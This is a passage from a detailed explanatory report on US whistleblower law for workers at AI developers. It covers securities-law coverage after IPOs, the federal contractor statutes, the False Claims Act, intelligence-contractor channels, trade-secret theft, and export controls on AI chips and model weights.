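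A worker at a private company still faces two limits. A false claim that reached only customers is harder to connect to a sale of securities. Dodd-Frank also protects internal reports mainly by reference to other laws, including section 806, which may not apply to her employer. Her protection is clearest when the company punishes her for her report to the SEC rather than for an internal one.

### When a listing brings section 806 into force

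Section 806 applies to publicly traded companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and to subsidiaries and affiliates whose finances appear in a public company's consolidated accounts, such as Google DeepMind. However, many of Google DeepMind's staff work in London, and a federal appeals court held in *Garvey v. Administrative Review Board* (2022) that section 806 does not cover employment abroad.

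Other AI developers have gone public this year. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI earlier in 2026, did so in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Anthropic followed in November.

The statute covers a company that has a class of securities registered under section 12 of the Securities Exchange Act, which a stock exchange listing requires, or that must file reports under section 15(d) of that act. In an ordinary first listing, the duty to file reports begins when the SEC declares the company's registration statement effective. Coverage can therefore begin before the shares first trade, but filing a draft registration statement is not enough.

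Anthropic publicly filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), the SEC declared the statement effective on 18 November, and the company expected trading to begin the next day. An employee dismissed on 19 November for internally reporting misleading safety claims could have used section 806 on the ground that she worked for a public company, but an employee dismissed on 17 November could not.

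An employee who made her report in October and lost her job in December would be in a less certain position. The text seems to help her, because it restricts what a covered company may do and sets no date for the report. *Lawson Opinion Explained, but Lack of Protected Activity Sinks Whistleblower Claim* (Nelson, 2014) describes the closest case. SVOX, a private company, dismissed Kurt Fuqua before a public company bought it. The judge thought that a former employee in this position might be able to sue over later retaliation if he also made his report after the company became public. The judge dismissed Fuqua's claims for other reasons, and his reasoning does not settle what happens when an employee reports before the company becomes public and is retaliated against afterward. A worker at a newly listed company can reduce the risk by repeating her report in writing after the registration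 takes effect.

OpenAI's employees cannot yet rely on a stock market listing to bring them under section 806. The company filed confidentially for an IPO in June (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026), but a confidential filing does not make the section apply. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it would not rush to go public (Estrada, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). By December, OpenAI had moved the expected listing to the first half of 2027, EconoTimes reported.

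A private AI developer would not bring itself under section 806 by voluntarily publishing the kind of reports that public companies file with the SEC. Courts and the Department of Labor have interpreted the filing requirement strictly, as *2009 Midwinter Meeting Report* (Lechner, Zuckerman and colleagues, 2009) explains. The Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Digest* (2014) gives the example of New World Pasta, which kept filing some SEC reports because it had promised its lenders that it would. The company's legal duty to file had lapsed, so section 806 did not apply.

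### Contractors and outside evaluators

In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that section 806 protects employees of a public company's private contractors and subcontractors. The plaintiffs, Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang, worked for private firms that managed and advised Fidelity's mutual funds, which were subject to SEC reporting rules but had no employees of their own. The dissenting justices worried that the ruling had no clear limit and might even let a babysitter sue a parent who worked for a public company.

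An employee of a private firm that tests a listed developer's models might learn that the developer has told investors about a test nobody ran. If she reports this to the developer's audit committee and her firm fires her to please the developer, *Lawson* gives her a good argument. Her argument would be weaker if she had reported that her firm billed the developer for tests it never ran. In *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research* (2014), a federal judge in Pennsylvania rejected a similar claim because the contractor was allegedly cheating the public company, which was not itself deceiving its shareholders.

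OpenAI employees might try the same route, because the company supplies models to Microsoft and other public companies. An employee who reported that Microsoft was misleading its shareholders about one of those models would have a plausible claim. If she instead reported that OpenAI had misled its own investors, the link to a public company would be much weaker, and she would do better to rely on Dodd-Frank.

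### Proving that the report contributed to the dismissal

Section 806 uses the contributing-factor test. The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on that test in *Murray v. UBS Securities* helped workers, but later proceedings in the case were less favourable to them.

Trevor Murray, a bond strategist at the Swiss bank UBS, told a supervisor in December 2011 and January 2012 that traders were pressing him to slant research that SEC rules required him to produce independently. UBS dismissed him about a month after the second report. A jury found for him in 2017, and he won $903,300. An appeals court overturned the verdict because the jury had not considered retaliatory intent, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision.

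The Second Circuit overturned the verdict again, by two votes to one, in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025). The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss Murray. The majority thought this too broad because the report must have helped cause the dismissal. It gave the example of a company that asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before dismissing a whistleblower. The report affected how the company reached its decision, but it may not have made the dismissal more likely.

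Other federal appeals courts have used the broader wording. One is the Ninth Circuit, which used it when applying a railway safety law with the same causation test. That circuit covers California, where several of the largest developers are based. The Second Circuit replied that none of the courts Murray cited had considered whether the phrase belonged in jury instructions. In November 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the dispute, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). The trial judge ordered a new trial in February 2026, but the parties settled the next month, according to Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al* (2026).

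An AI worker in New York should therefore look for evidence that her report changed the outcome. Evidence that a manager added her name to a list of planned layoffs the day after she complained would be much stronger than an email showing that the legal department discussed her complaint.

### Awards and the SEC's AI cases

To qualify for an award, a whistleblower must voluntarily give the SEC original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions above $1 million. If the SEC does not expect the largest possible award to exceed $5 million, which corresponds to sanctions of about $16.7 million, it presumes that the whistleblower should receive the full 30%. The presumption does not apply if the whistleblower took part in the misconduct, delayed unreasonably or interfered with the company's internal reporting system. The SEC can also pay less if the whistleblower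 gave only limited help. Workers do not have to report internally first, but doing so can increase the percentage when the presumption does not apply.

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) shows that whistleblowers can't count on an award. The agency received about 27,000 tips that year, including about 12,000 from two people. It awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and denied awards to 275. It reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited too long to report. In another case, it approved an award for someone who had substantially advanced an investigation, but paid nothing because it had collected no money.

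The total had been $255 million the year before, according to Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026). The SEC then denied all 24 award claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. But by August the agency had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people, by Whistleblower Network News' count.

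The SEC has brought several cases over false claims about AI, but the public record rarely shows whether an insider prompted one, because Dodd-Frank generally bars the agency from revealing information that could identify a whistleblower. In April 2025 it sued Albert Saniger, founder of Nate, a private company with a shopping app. The SEC alleged that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers were making them by hand. A few months earlier, it found that Presto Automation, a listed company, misled investors about how often its AI for taking drive-through orders needed human help.

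Both cases concerned what a product could do, and a claim about safety testing would be less familiar to the SEC. The agency did not fine Presto, so even an insider who had supplied all the evidence would have received no award.

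## Reporting problems in AI built for the government, including classified work

When an AI developer sells to the federal government, its workers gain protections that apply even if the company is not publicly traded and has not misled investors. Two nearly identical statutes forbid contractors to punish employees for certain reports: 41 U.S.C. 4712, for work with civilian agencies, and 10 U.S.C. 4701, for work with the Department of Defense and NASA. Both protect employees who warn of some kinds of danger, even if nobody has broken a law. Neither covers work for the intelligence agencies, where weaker rules apply.

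### The contractor statutes

The civilian statute, in Title 41 of the U.S. Code (Public Contracts), protects employees of contractors, subcontractors, grantees, subgrantees and personal services contractors. Suppose an agency buys an AI system from a consulting firm, the firm licenses the model from a developer, and the developer pays a small company to test it. The small company's testers can have the same protection as the consulting firm's employees. However, the statute does not define "subcontractor", and a developer might argue that it isn't one because it only supplied standard commercial software.

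Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cite this statute as a model for protecting outside evaluators because it covers people based on the work they do, not just on who formally employs them. They also point out that many evaluators test models under unpaid partnerships with developers. These evaluators would have trouble showing that their organisations are subcontractors.

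The worker must reasonably believe that her information is evidence of at least one of these:

- gross mismanagement of a federal contract or grant
- a gross waste of federal funds
- an abuse of authority relating to a federal contract or grant
- a violation of a law, rule or regulation related to a federal contract or grant, including the competition for a contract
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

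The defence statute, in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, has the same list but limits the first four items to the contracts, grants and funds of the Defense Department and NASA. Neither list includes national security. A worker who reports that foreign spies could copy her company's model weights would therefore have to show that the theft would endanger public health or safety, or that the weak security violates a rule related to the contract. The first argument is reasonable if the model can help someone make a biological weapon, but much harder to make if the only harm is that a rival state gets a better model.

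Both statutes protect reports to the same recipients. Outside the company, these are members of Congress and representatives of its committees, inspectors general, GAO, agency employees responsible for overseeing or managing the contract, authorised officials of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency, and courts and grand juries. Inside the company, the recipient must be responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct. A compliance officer clearly qualifies, but a team leader may not.

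A report may not be protected if it goes to the wrong official, even at the right agency. An agency employee who uses the model every day but does not oversee the contract is not on the list, and neither is a CAISI scientist who only tests the model. The Project On Government Oversight's *Hill Encourages DoD IG to Protect Contractor Whistleblowers* describes a letter in which members of Congress from both parties criticised the Defense Department's inspector general for an "extremely limited definition" of the department staff who could receive protected reports. A worker who wants to tell a programme manager can avoid this problem by also sending the report to the inspector general.

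### The inspector general's investigation

A worker who suffers retaliation has three years to complain to the inspector general of the agency that awarded the contract. The Defense Department's rules, in *Whistleblower Protections for Contractor Employees*, require a signed complaint that names the contractor and describes what the worker reported, who received the report and the retaliation that followed. A worker who does not know the contract number can describe the contract instead, which helps engineers who know what a model is for but have never seen the contract paperwork.

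The inspector general must investigate unless the complaint is frivolous, fails to allege a prohibited reprisal, or repeats one that the worker has already taken to another tribunal. The inspector general should issue a report within 180 days, but can take up to 180 days longer if the worker agrees. The head of the agency then has 30 days to deny relief or order a remedy, which can include reinstatement, compensation and legal costs.

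If the agency denies relief, or has issued no order 210 days after the complaint, the worker can sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. Agreeing to an extension therefore delays her access to court. It may still be worthwhile if the investigators are making progress, because their findings are admissible at trial, including any against her.

The contributing-factor test applies throughout. An official's request to remove the worker is not a defense for the employer unless the official had authority to order the removal and left the employer no choice. No employment agreement can waive these rights.

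### Which frontier developers are contractors

In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Google, OpenAI and xAI later agreed to put their models on classified military networks. Their models are also available for unclassified work on GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI platform (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). In 2025, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for much of the government, arranged for agencies, including civilian ones, to buy ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for a dollar or less each.

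It is less clear whether Anthropic still has any federal contract, subcontract or grant, and an employee there would need to find out. The company refused to let the military use its models without contractual limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. A federal judge ruled against the Pentagon in August 2026, but a designation under a second law was still before an appeals court in September. By then the military had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to an official cited in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

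Even the Pentagon awards may not count as contracts under the defence statute. The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts* reports that the awards are prototype "other transaction" agreements. Such agreements are exempt from laws that apply only to procurement contracts, but not from unrelated laws such as export controls and criminal law, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOD's New Rules of the Road* (2018).

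The worker's best argument is that the defence statute covers any "contract awarded by the head of an agency", not only procurement contracts. *Other Transactions Are Government Contracts* (2019) supports her, arguing that the power to make these agreements is essentially a power to make government contracts. The company could reply that Congress named contracts and grants but not other transactions. The worker's reading fits the text better, but the question appears unsettled.

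She can partly avoid it if her employer also has an ordinary defence contract. Google sells cloud computing to the Pentagon, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, launches the Pentagon's satellites. However, large companies often sign government contracts through a subsidiary. The Pentagon listed OpenAI Public Sector LLC as the recipient of OpenAI's award, so an engineer employed by a different OpenAI company might have to show that she also counts as an employee of the contractor. Agencies must ensure that contractors give staff written notice of their rights under either statute, so whether her employer has ever sent one is a useful clue to whether it is a contractor.

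### Workers with no role in the contract

Both statutes protect an "employee of a contractor" and do not say that the employee must work on the government contract. Zuckerman Law's *Whistleblower Protection Law for Employees of Government Contractors and Grantees* describes the coverage more narrowly, as everyone who performs work on a contract or grant. The statutory text supports the broader reading, so an engineer who works only on a contractor's consumer chatbot can argue that she is covered.

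The subject of her report is a bigger obstacle. Reports of mismanagement, waste, abuse of authority or violations of law are covered only if they involve federal contracts, grants or money. The text does not place the same limit on reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This matters a great deal for the engineer whose biological weapons finding was ignored, because she probably has no violation to report. If her employer is a contractor, she could take the finding to an inspector general or the FBI and argue that the contractor statutes protect her.

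The company would argue that Congress wrote these laws to protect government contracts, not to cover every product a contractor makes. A judge might accept that, and even if not, the engineer would still have to meet the demanding test for a substantial and specific danger. The engineer's argument is stronger if an agency uses the same model.

It is stronger still if the contract requires the company to report such dangers. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the four Pentagon agreements provide for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" and for briefings on how the models perform. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that letting companies report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. If a developer left the biological weapons finding out of a forecast the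 Pentagon was paying for, the engineer could report possible fraud on the government as well as a danger.

### How a false safety claim becomes a false claim for payment

The False Claims Act makes it unlawful to knowingly submit a false claim for federal money or to use a false statement to get one paid. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so managers cannot escape liability by refusing to open a test report. A company that violates the act owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The act covers requests for federal money under any type of agreement, so it can apply to an "other transaction" agreement.

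An invoice with an accurate price can still be a false claim. For example, if a contract requires a developer to test a model before each update, the developer makes a false claim by stating on an invoice that it ran a test it skipped. A developer that lied about its testing to win the contract may be liable for every payment that followed. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a claim can also be false if it makes specific statements about a product or service but does not disclose a failure to meet an important requirement.

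The same decision gave companies their main defence, which is that the false statement was not material to the government's decision to pay. Minor breaches are not material. If an agency keeps paying in full after learning of the failure, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material either. A developer accused of skipping one test would therefore look for emails showing that agency officials knew and did not object.

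The Justice Department has repeatedly used the False Claims Act against companies that misdescribed their cybersecurity. In March 2025, the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million. It had reported a cybersecurity score of 104, against a maximum of 110, and did not correct it for almost a year after a consultant told it the score was minus 142. The insider who brought the case received $851,000.

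The settlement with Illumina, a maker of genetic sequencing machines, is closer to the sale of a flawed AI model. In July 2025, Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million, without admitting liability, to resolve allegations that it sold agencies machines whose software had security weaknesses while claiming that the software met recognised standards. The government argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines. Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director who brought the case, received $1.9 million. By the same reasoning, the government could bring a case over a defective AI model before it caused an accident.

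### Suing on the government's behalf

A private person can sue under the False Claims Act in the government's name. Her lawyer files the complaint in federal court under seal, which hides it from the company and the public. The lawyer also gives the Justice Department a copy of the complaint and a written account of substantially all her important evidence. The department has 60 days to investigate but often gets extensions, and cases can stay secret for years.

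If the department takes over the case and recovers money, she normally receives 15 to 25% of it. If it declines and she wins on her own, her share is 25 to 30%. The court can reduce these shares if she planned the fraud, and she may get nothing if a colleague sued over the same fraud first or if the main facts were already public.

Even when the government lets a whistleblower proceed alone, the Justice Department can step in later and have the case dismissed over her objection, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023). These lawsuits also face a constitutional challenge. In *Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates* (2024), a federal judge in Florida held that private people cannot constitutionally exercise this much government power. That ruling was appealed, and other courts have found the lawsuits constitutional.

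Section 3730(h) of the act separately forbids retaliation against employees, contractors and agents. It protects lawful steps towards a lawsuit and "other efforts" to stop a violation. It has no list of approved recipients, so it can protect someone who tells only her supervisor. A worker does not have to file or win a lawsuit to be protected, and if the company punishes her, she can go straight to court to seek reinstatement and double back pay.

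An engineer's efforts must still concern fraud on the government. If she tells her manager only that a model is unsafe, she may lose, as Karl Wirth did against Salesforce. She should therefore say that the company is charging the government for something it did not deliver.

### The defective model

Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs agrees to pay a developer $10 million for a model that summarises patients' medical records. Under the contract, the model may omit a listed drug allergy in no more than one summary in a thousand. In the developer's final test, it does so in one summary in fifty. A manager reruns the test on short, simple records and sends the agency only the new, passing result. The company delivers the model and submits its invoices.

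An engineer who saw both results has an unusually strong case because she can report a violation related to a federal contract and a danger to patients, and the invoices may be false claims. The department's inspector general is the best first recipient, because section 4712 protects the report and the office can investigate possible fraud. Section 4712 also protects a report to the official who manages the contract, who could take the model out of use sooner. Reporting only to CAISI or the FTC would be much riskier.

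If she wants an award, she should speak to a lawyer before she reports widely, because another insider might sue first. Suppose the agency has paid the full $10 million for a model that is worthless to it. Three times that loss is $30 million, so her share would be $4.5 million to $7.5 million if the Justice Department took the case and recovered the full amount. Most cases settle for less. An agency that bought its model for a dollar under one of the 2025 deals would have almost no loss to triple, although the penalties would still apply.

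Small changes to the facts would weaken the case. If the contract sets no error limit, she needs to identify another false statement, perhaps in the sales material. If the company sends both results and the agency accepts the model anyway, there is probably no fraud, but she can still report the danger to patients. If the agency's own doctors discover the errors before she reports them, section 4712 still protects her because it does not require the information to be new. But her chance of an award could shrink if the facts also became public.

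### Classified work outside the intelligence agencies

Much classified work is not intelligence work. The Intercept found that an amended Pentagon contract provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside government staff at sites including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. If such an engineer learns that her company exaggerated a model's test results, she can still use section 4701, assuming it covers other transactions.

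However, the statute gives her no new right to disclose classified information. It protects a report to any member of Congress, but it does not permit her to email a secret test result to a congressional office. She could call the inspector general on an ordinary phone line, say she has a classified concern about an AI contract, and ask for a secure way to explain it. She should not put the details in an online complaint form, even the inspector general's, unless the system is approved for information at that level.

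A report about how the military uses a model is more complicated. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department, lists mass domestic surveillance among the uses the company does not allow. An engineer who reports officials for using the model this way would have a strong claim to protection if the surveillance breaks a law related to the contract. If it breaks only the company's terms, she would have to argue that the officials abused their authority. The statute defines abuse of authority as an arbitrary exercise of authority that is inconsistent with the department's mission or the successful performance of the contract. The department would probably reply that the surveillance was part of its mission.

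Lawsuits over classified work can also fail for reasons unrelated to their merits. Nira Schwartz, an engineer at the defence company TRW, brought a False Claims Act case in the 1990s alleging that the company had faked tests of software meant to tell missile warheads from decoys. A federal court dismissed the case after the government argued that a trial would expose state secrets.

### The exception for intelligence contracts

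Sections 4712 and 4701 do not protect an intelligence contractor's employee if her report relates to an intelligence agency's activities or if she discovered the problem while working for one. For example, a model that identifies buildings in satellite images might make far more mistakes than its developer admitted. An engineer who finds this while working for an Army logistics office can use section 4701, but one who finds it while working for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency cannot, even if the Army office uses the same model.

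The second engineer has to rely on 50 U.S.C. 3234, which Congress wrote for intelligence agency employees and extended to contractors' employees in 2018. It forbids reprisals for lawful reports of violations of federal law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but it does not list a danger to national security as such.

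| Work | Statute | Recipients include | Who finally decides a retaliation claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency | 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Inspectors general, any member of Congress, contract managers, law enforcement, responsible people in the company | A federal court, with a jury if either side asks |
| Defence, outside intelligence | 10 U.S.C. 4701 | The same | The same |
| Intelligence agency | 50 U.S.C. 3234 | The agency's head or inspector general, the Director of National Intelligence, the congressional intelligence committees and their members | Usually the agency's head |

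An intelligence contractor's employee who takes an unclassified concern to her local member of Congress can lose whistleblower protection unless that member sits on an intelligence committee. A Veterans Affairs contractor's employee would be protected in the same situation.

### Retaliation through a security clearance

An agency can end a cleared worker's career by suspending her security clearance, without asking the company to dismiss her. She can then no longer do classified work, and her employer may have no other job for her. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the reasons for denying a clearance. Courts have since been very reluctant to question these decisions.

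Under 50 U.S.C. 3341(j), agency officials may not deny, suspend or revoke a security clearance to punish a lawful report. The ban covers employees of contractors and subcontractors, and it is not limited to intelligence work. A worker has to take her complaint through the agency's own appeal process, because the section gives her no right to sue. If the company removed her from a classified project but the agency did not change her clearance, her complaint is about an employment decision, and section 4701 may allow her to take it to a jury.

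### Taking an urgent concern to Congress

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 created a way for intelligence employees and contractors to take classified complaints to Congress. Despite its name, the act mainly governs how complaints are delivered, and protection from reprisal comes from sections 3234 and 3341(j). A complaint must raise an "urgent concern". This includes a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity involving classified information, or a false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity. Differences of opinion about public policy do not count.

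This definition suits some AI concerns better than section 3234 does. A model that regularly invents sources in intelligence reports could be a serious deficiency even if it breaks no law and endangers nobody's health. An analyst who simply thinks the agency should not use AI for such reports has a policy disagreement.

The worker first takes her complaint to the inspector general, who normally has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency or the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or passes it on inaccurately, the worker can contact the committees herself. Before doing so, she must tell the inspector general and then follow the agency's instructions for contacting them securely.

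Officials can still delay a complaint. In August 2019, the intelligence community's inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence did not forward it to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days, and the Justice Department advised that it was not legally an urgent concern. The committees received it in late September, after the inspector general had told them it existed and the dispute had become public.

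### Using the wrong channel

Sections 3234 and 3341(j) protect only lawful disclosures. A worker who gives classified information to someone without authority to receive it can lose that protection, lose her clearance and go to prison, even if the problem was real or the recipient was another part of the government. A classified report about a misleading test result does not belong in the SEC's online tip form, even if the company's statements also misled investors.

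In 2017, Reality Winner, who worked for an NSA contractor, sent The Intercept a classified report on Russian attempts to interfere in US elections. She was sentenced to more than five years in prison. Defendants in such cases have generally not been able to argue that the public benefited from the leak.

A worker reporting a problem in classified work can share classified details with her own lawyer only if the lawyer has a clearance and the agency's permission. Without giving classified details, she can usually still tell a lawyer that she works for a contractor, has a concern and needs help reaching the inspector general. A False Claims Act lawsuit is filed under seal, but the seal does not make an ordinary court filing system safe for classified information. Taking a classified document home as evidence may be a crime, even if the worker shows it to nobody.

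An employee who sends unclassified information to the wrong person has probably committed no crime, but her employer may be free to punish her. She can reduce this risk by promptly making the same report to a recipient the statute lists, though the company might still say it dismissed her for the first report.

### Claims that end inside the executive branch

The main criticism of the intelligence statutes is that the government judges complaints about itself. An inspector general investigates the retaliation claim, and the worker can then ask a panel of three inspectors general, led by the one for the intelligence community, to review the case. The panel can only recommend a remedy, which the head of the agency can accept or reject. The worker cannot take the claim to a jury.

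Inspectors general are meant to be independent, but the president can remove them. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's. A federal judge later found that the dismissals broke the law but declined to reinstate those who sued.

Defenders of the system reply that a trial could expose secrets and that judges are poorly placed to decide whom an agency can trust with them. They can also point out that the review panel draws on inspectors general from outside the worker's agency and that the intelligence committees can intervene. These arguments are strongest when the dispute is about a clearance, and much weaker when a private company has fired an engineer and the agency has not judged whether she can be trusted. Federal courts already handle classified evidence in criminal trials, under a 1980 law that lets judges approve summaries in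 place of secret documents. Courts could use similar methods to decide why a company fired someone.

Congress may soon revise some of these rules. Vance (2026), in *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*, reports that the House Intelligence Committee approved its version of the annual intelligence bill in July, with expanded oversight authorities. The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes an intelligence authorisation act as Division F, but it was still a bill, so the existing rules continued to apply. Congress has often used these annual acts to change whistleblower procedures, so a cleared worker should have her lawyer check the final version of Division F before she decides whom to report to.

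## Reporting model theft, chip smuggling and export violations

An employee who copies a model for a foreign rival, or a distributor who sends AI chips to a banned buyer in China, can commit a national-security crime even if their company has no government contract. Whether a worker who notices has a crime to report depends on how far events have gone. A completed theft or shipment is a federal offence. One still under way usually is too, because the main statutes also punish attempts and conspiracies. If the company has only left its model weights exposed to theft, there is usually no offence until somebody tries to steal them.

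### Stealing a model

The FBI investigates two crimes created by the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) is taking or copying a secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, knowing or intending that this will harm the owner. It carries up to ten years in prison. Economic espionage (section 1831) is stealing a trade secret knowing or intending that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. It carries up to 15 years.

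Information is a trade secret only if it has value because others do not know it and the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The weights of a closed model would normally qualify. But the worse a company's security is, the more easily a thief can argue that it did not take reasonable measures, so the weights were not a trade secret. An engineer who warns that anyone on the staff can download the weights may therefore be pointing out a future defendant's best argument.

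In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of trade secret theft. Ding had copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly working with technology companies in China. According to prosecutors, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in December 2023 to make it look as if he was at work when he was in China. Someone who noticed the uploads in 2022 could have reported a crime in progress without knowing which secrets he was taking.

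### Exports, including those that never leave the country

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports that could harm national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules and has its own enforcement agents. A wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The bureau can also impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, generally without proving that the violation was intentional.

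The "deemed export" rule treats some disclosures inside the United States as exports. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the disclosure counts as an export to China. The rule does not cover disclosures to green card holders, refugees or people granted asylum. Commerce has also written exceptions to the rule into some of its controls on AI chips.

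The colleague must actually see or receive something that reveals the technology. If controlled files sit in a shared folder that he could open but never has, there has generally been no release, and therefore no export. A worker who finds such a folder should check the access records to see whether anyone opened the files, if her job includes looking at those records.

### Which chips and models need a licence

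Commerce controls AI chips mainly by a score called total processing performance. For a typical chip, this is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. Exporters need a licence to send chips that score 4,800 or more to China and some other countries. They also need one for some lower-scoring chips that have high performance for their area.

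Some chips can legally be exported to China, but only with a licence. In January 2026, Commerce began reviewing licence applications case by case for chips that have a performance score below 21,000 and meet a limit on memory speed. These include Nvidia's H200 but not its faster B200, which scores about 36,000. A company that ships an H200 to China without a licence breaks the law, even if Commerce would have approved one.

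Whether a sale needs an export licence can depend on who owns the buyer as well as where the buyer is. ChinaTechNews' *Senators Urge Tightening of Rules on Chip Contract Manufacturers* (2026) reports that the bureau recently clarified that sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in third countries, such as Malaysia, need a licence. Renting out computing time on a chip that stays in its data centre is generally not an export of the chip. However, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes a defence bill, released on 8 December, that would make Commerce require a licence for remote access to AI chips and would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

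The rules on model weights are much looser. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Commerce announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. A developer can still break export law by sending weights to an embargoed country such as Iran or to a buyer on one of Commerce's restricted lists, but exporting a model's weights generally doesn't require a licence merely because the model is powerful.

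Commerce can nevertheless restrict a particular model within days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. By 13 June the department had blocked foreign access to both, after officials reportedly found ways to bypass their safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the directive was meant to prevent foreign nationals from using the models, and that Anthropic took them offline to comply. The order went further than the deemed-export rule, which normally covers technology and source code, because it restricted mere use of the models.

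The controls lasted less than three weeks. Commerce lifted them after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). An employee who knows that a colleague secretly gave a foreign customer access on 20 June may still have a violation to report, because lifting a control does not normally excuse earlier breaches. If the colleague did so on 2 July, there is probably nothing to report.

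### Sanctions are a separate body of law

Economic sanctions prohibit dealings with particular countries, companies and people. Most are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, and the Treasury Department administers them. Sanctions and export controls overlap, but they use different lists. The Chinese company Huawei is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to it, but not on Treasury's main list of people and companies Americans may not do business with. An unlicensed sale of AI chips to Huawei therefore breaks export law but usually not sanctions law, while an unlicensed sale to a company in Iran can break both.

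The difference matters to a whistleblower because Congress has given people who report sanctions violations both protection and the chance of an award, but has given neither to people who report violations of the Export Control Reform Act.

| What the worker reports | Where to report it | Protection from retaliation | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights or other trade secrets | FBI | No employment statute; the criminal ban in 18 U.S.C. 1513(e) | Usually none |
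| Illegal export of chips or technology | Bureau of Industry and Security; FBI | The same | Usually none |
| Sanctions violation | Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN); Justice Department | Yes, under 31 U.S.C. 5323 | 10 to 30% of the money collected, where sanctions exceed $1 million |
| Corporate crime covered by the Justice Department's pilot | Justice Department, Criminal Division | None from the pilot itself | Up to 30% of the first $100 million forfeited |
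| Weak security, with no theft or false statement | No office with clear authority | None specific to weak security | None |

A worker can report the same facts to more than one office, and often should. If she isn't sure whether a buyer is under sanctions, she can tell both FinCEN and the Bureau of Industry and Security. Other statutes, such as Sarbanes-Oxley at a listed company, may protect her if the facts fit them.

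### FinCEN's award programme

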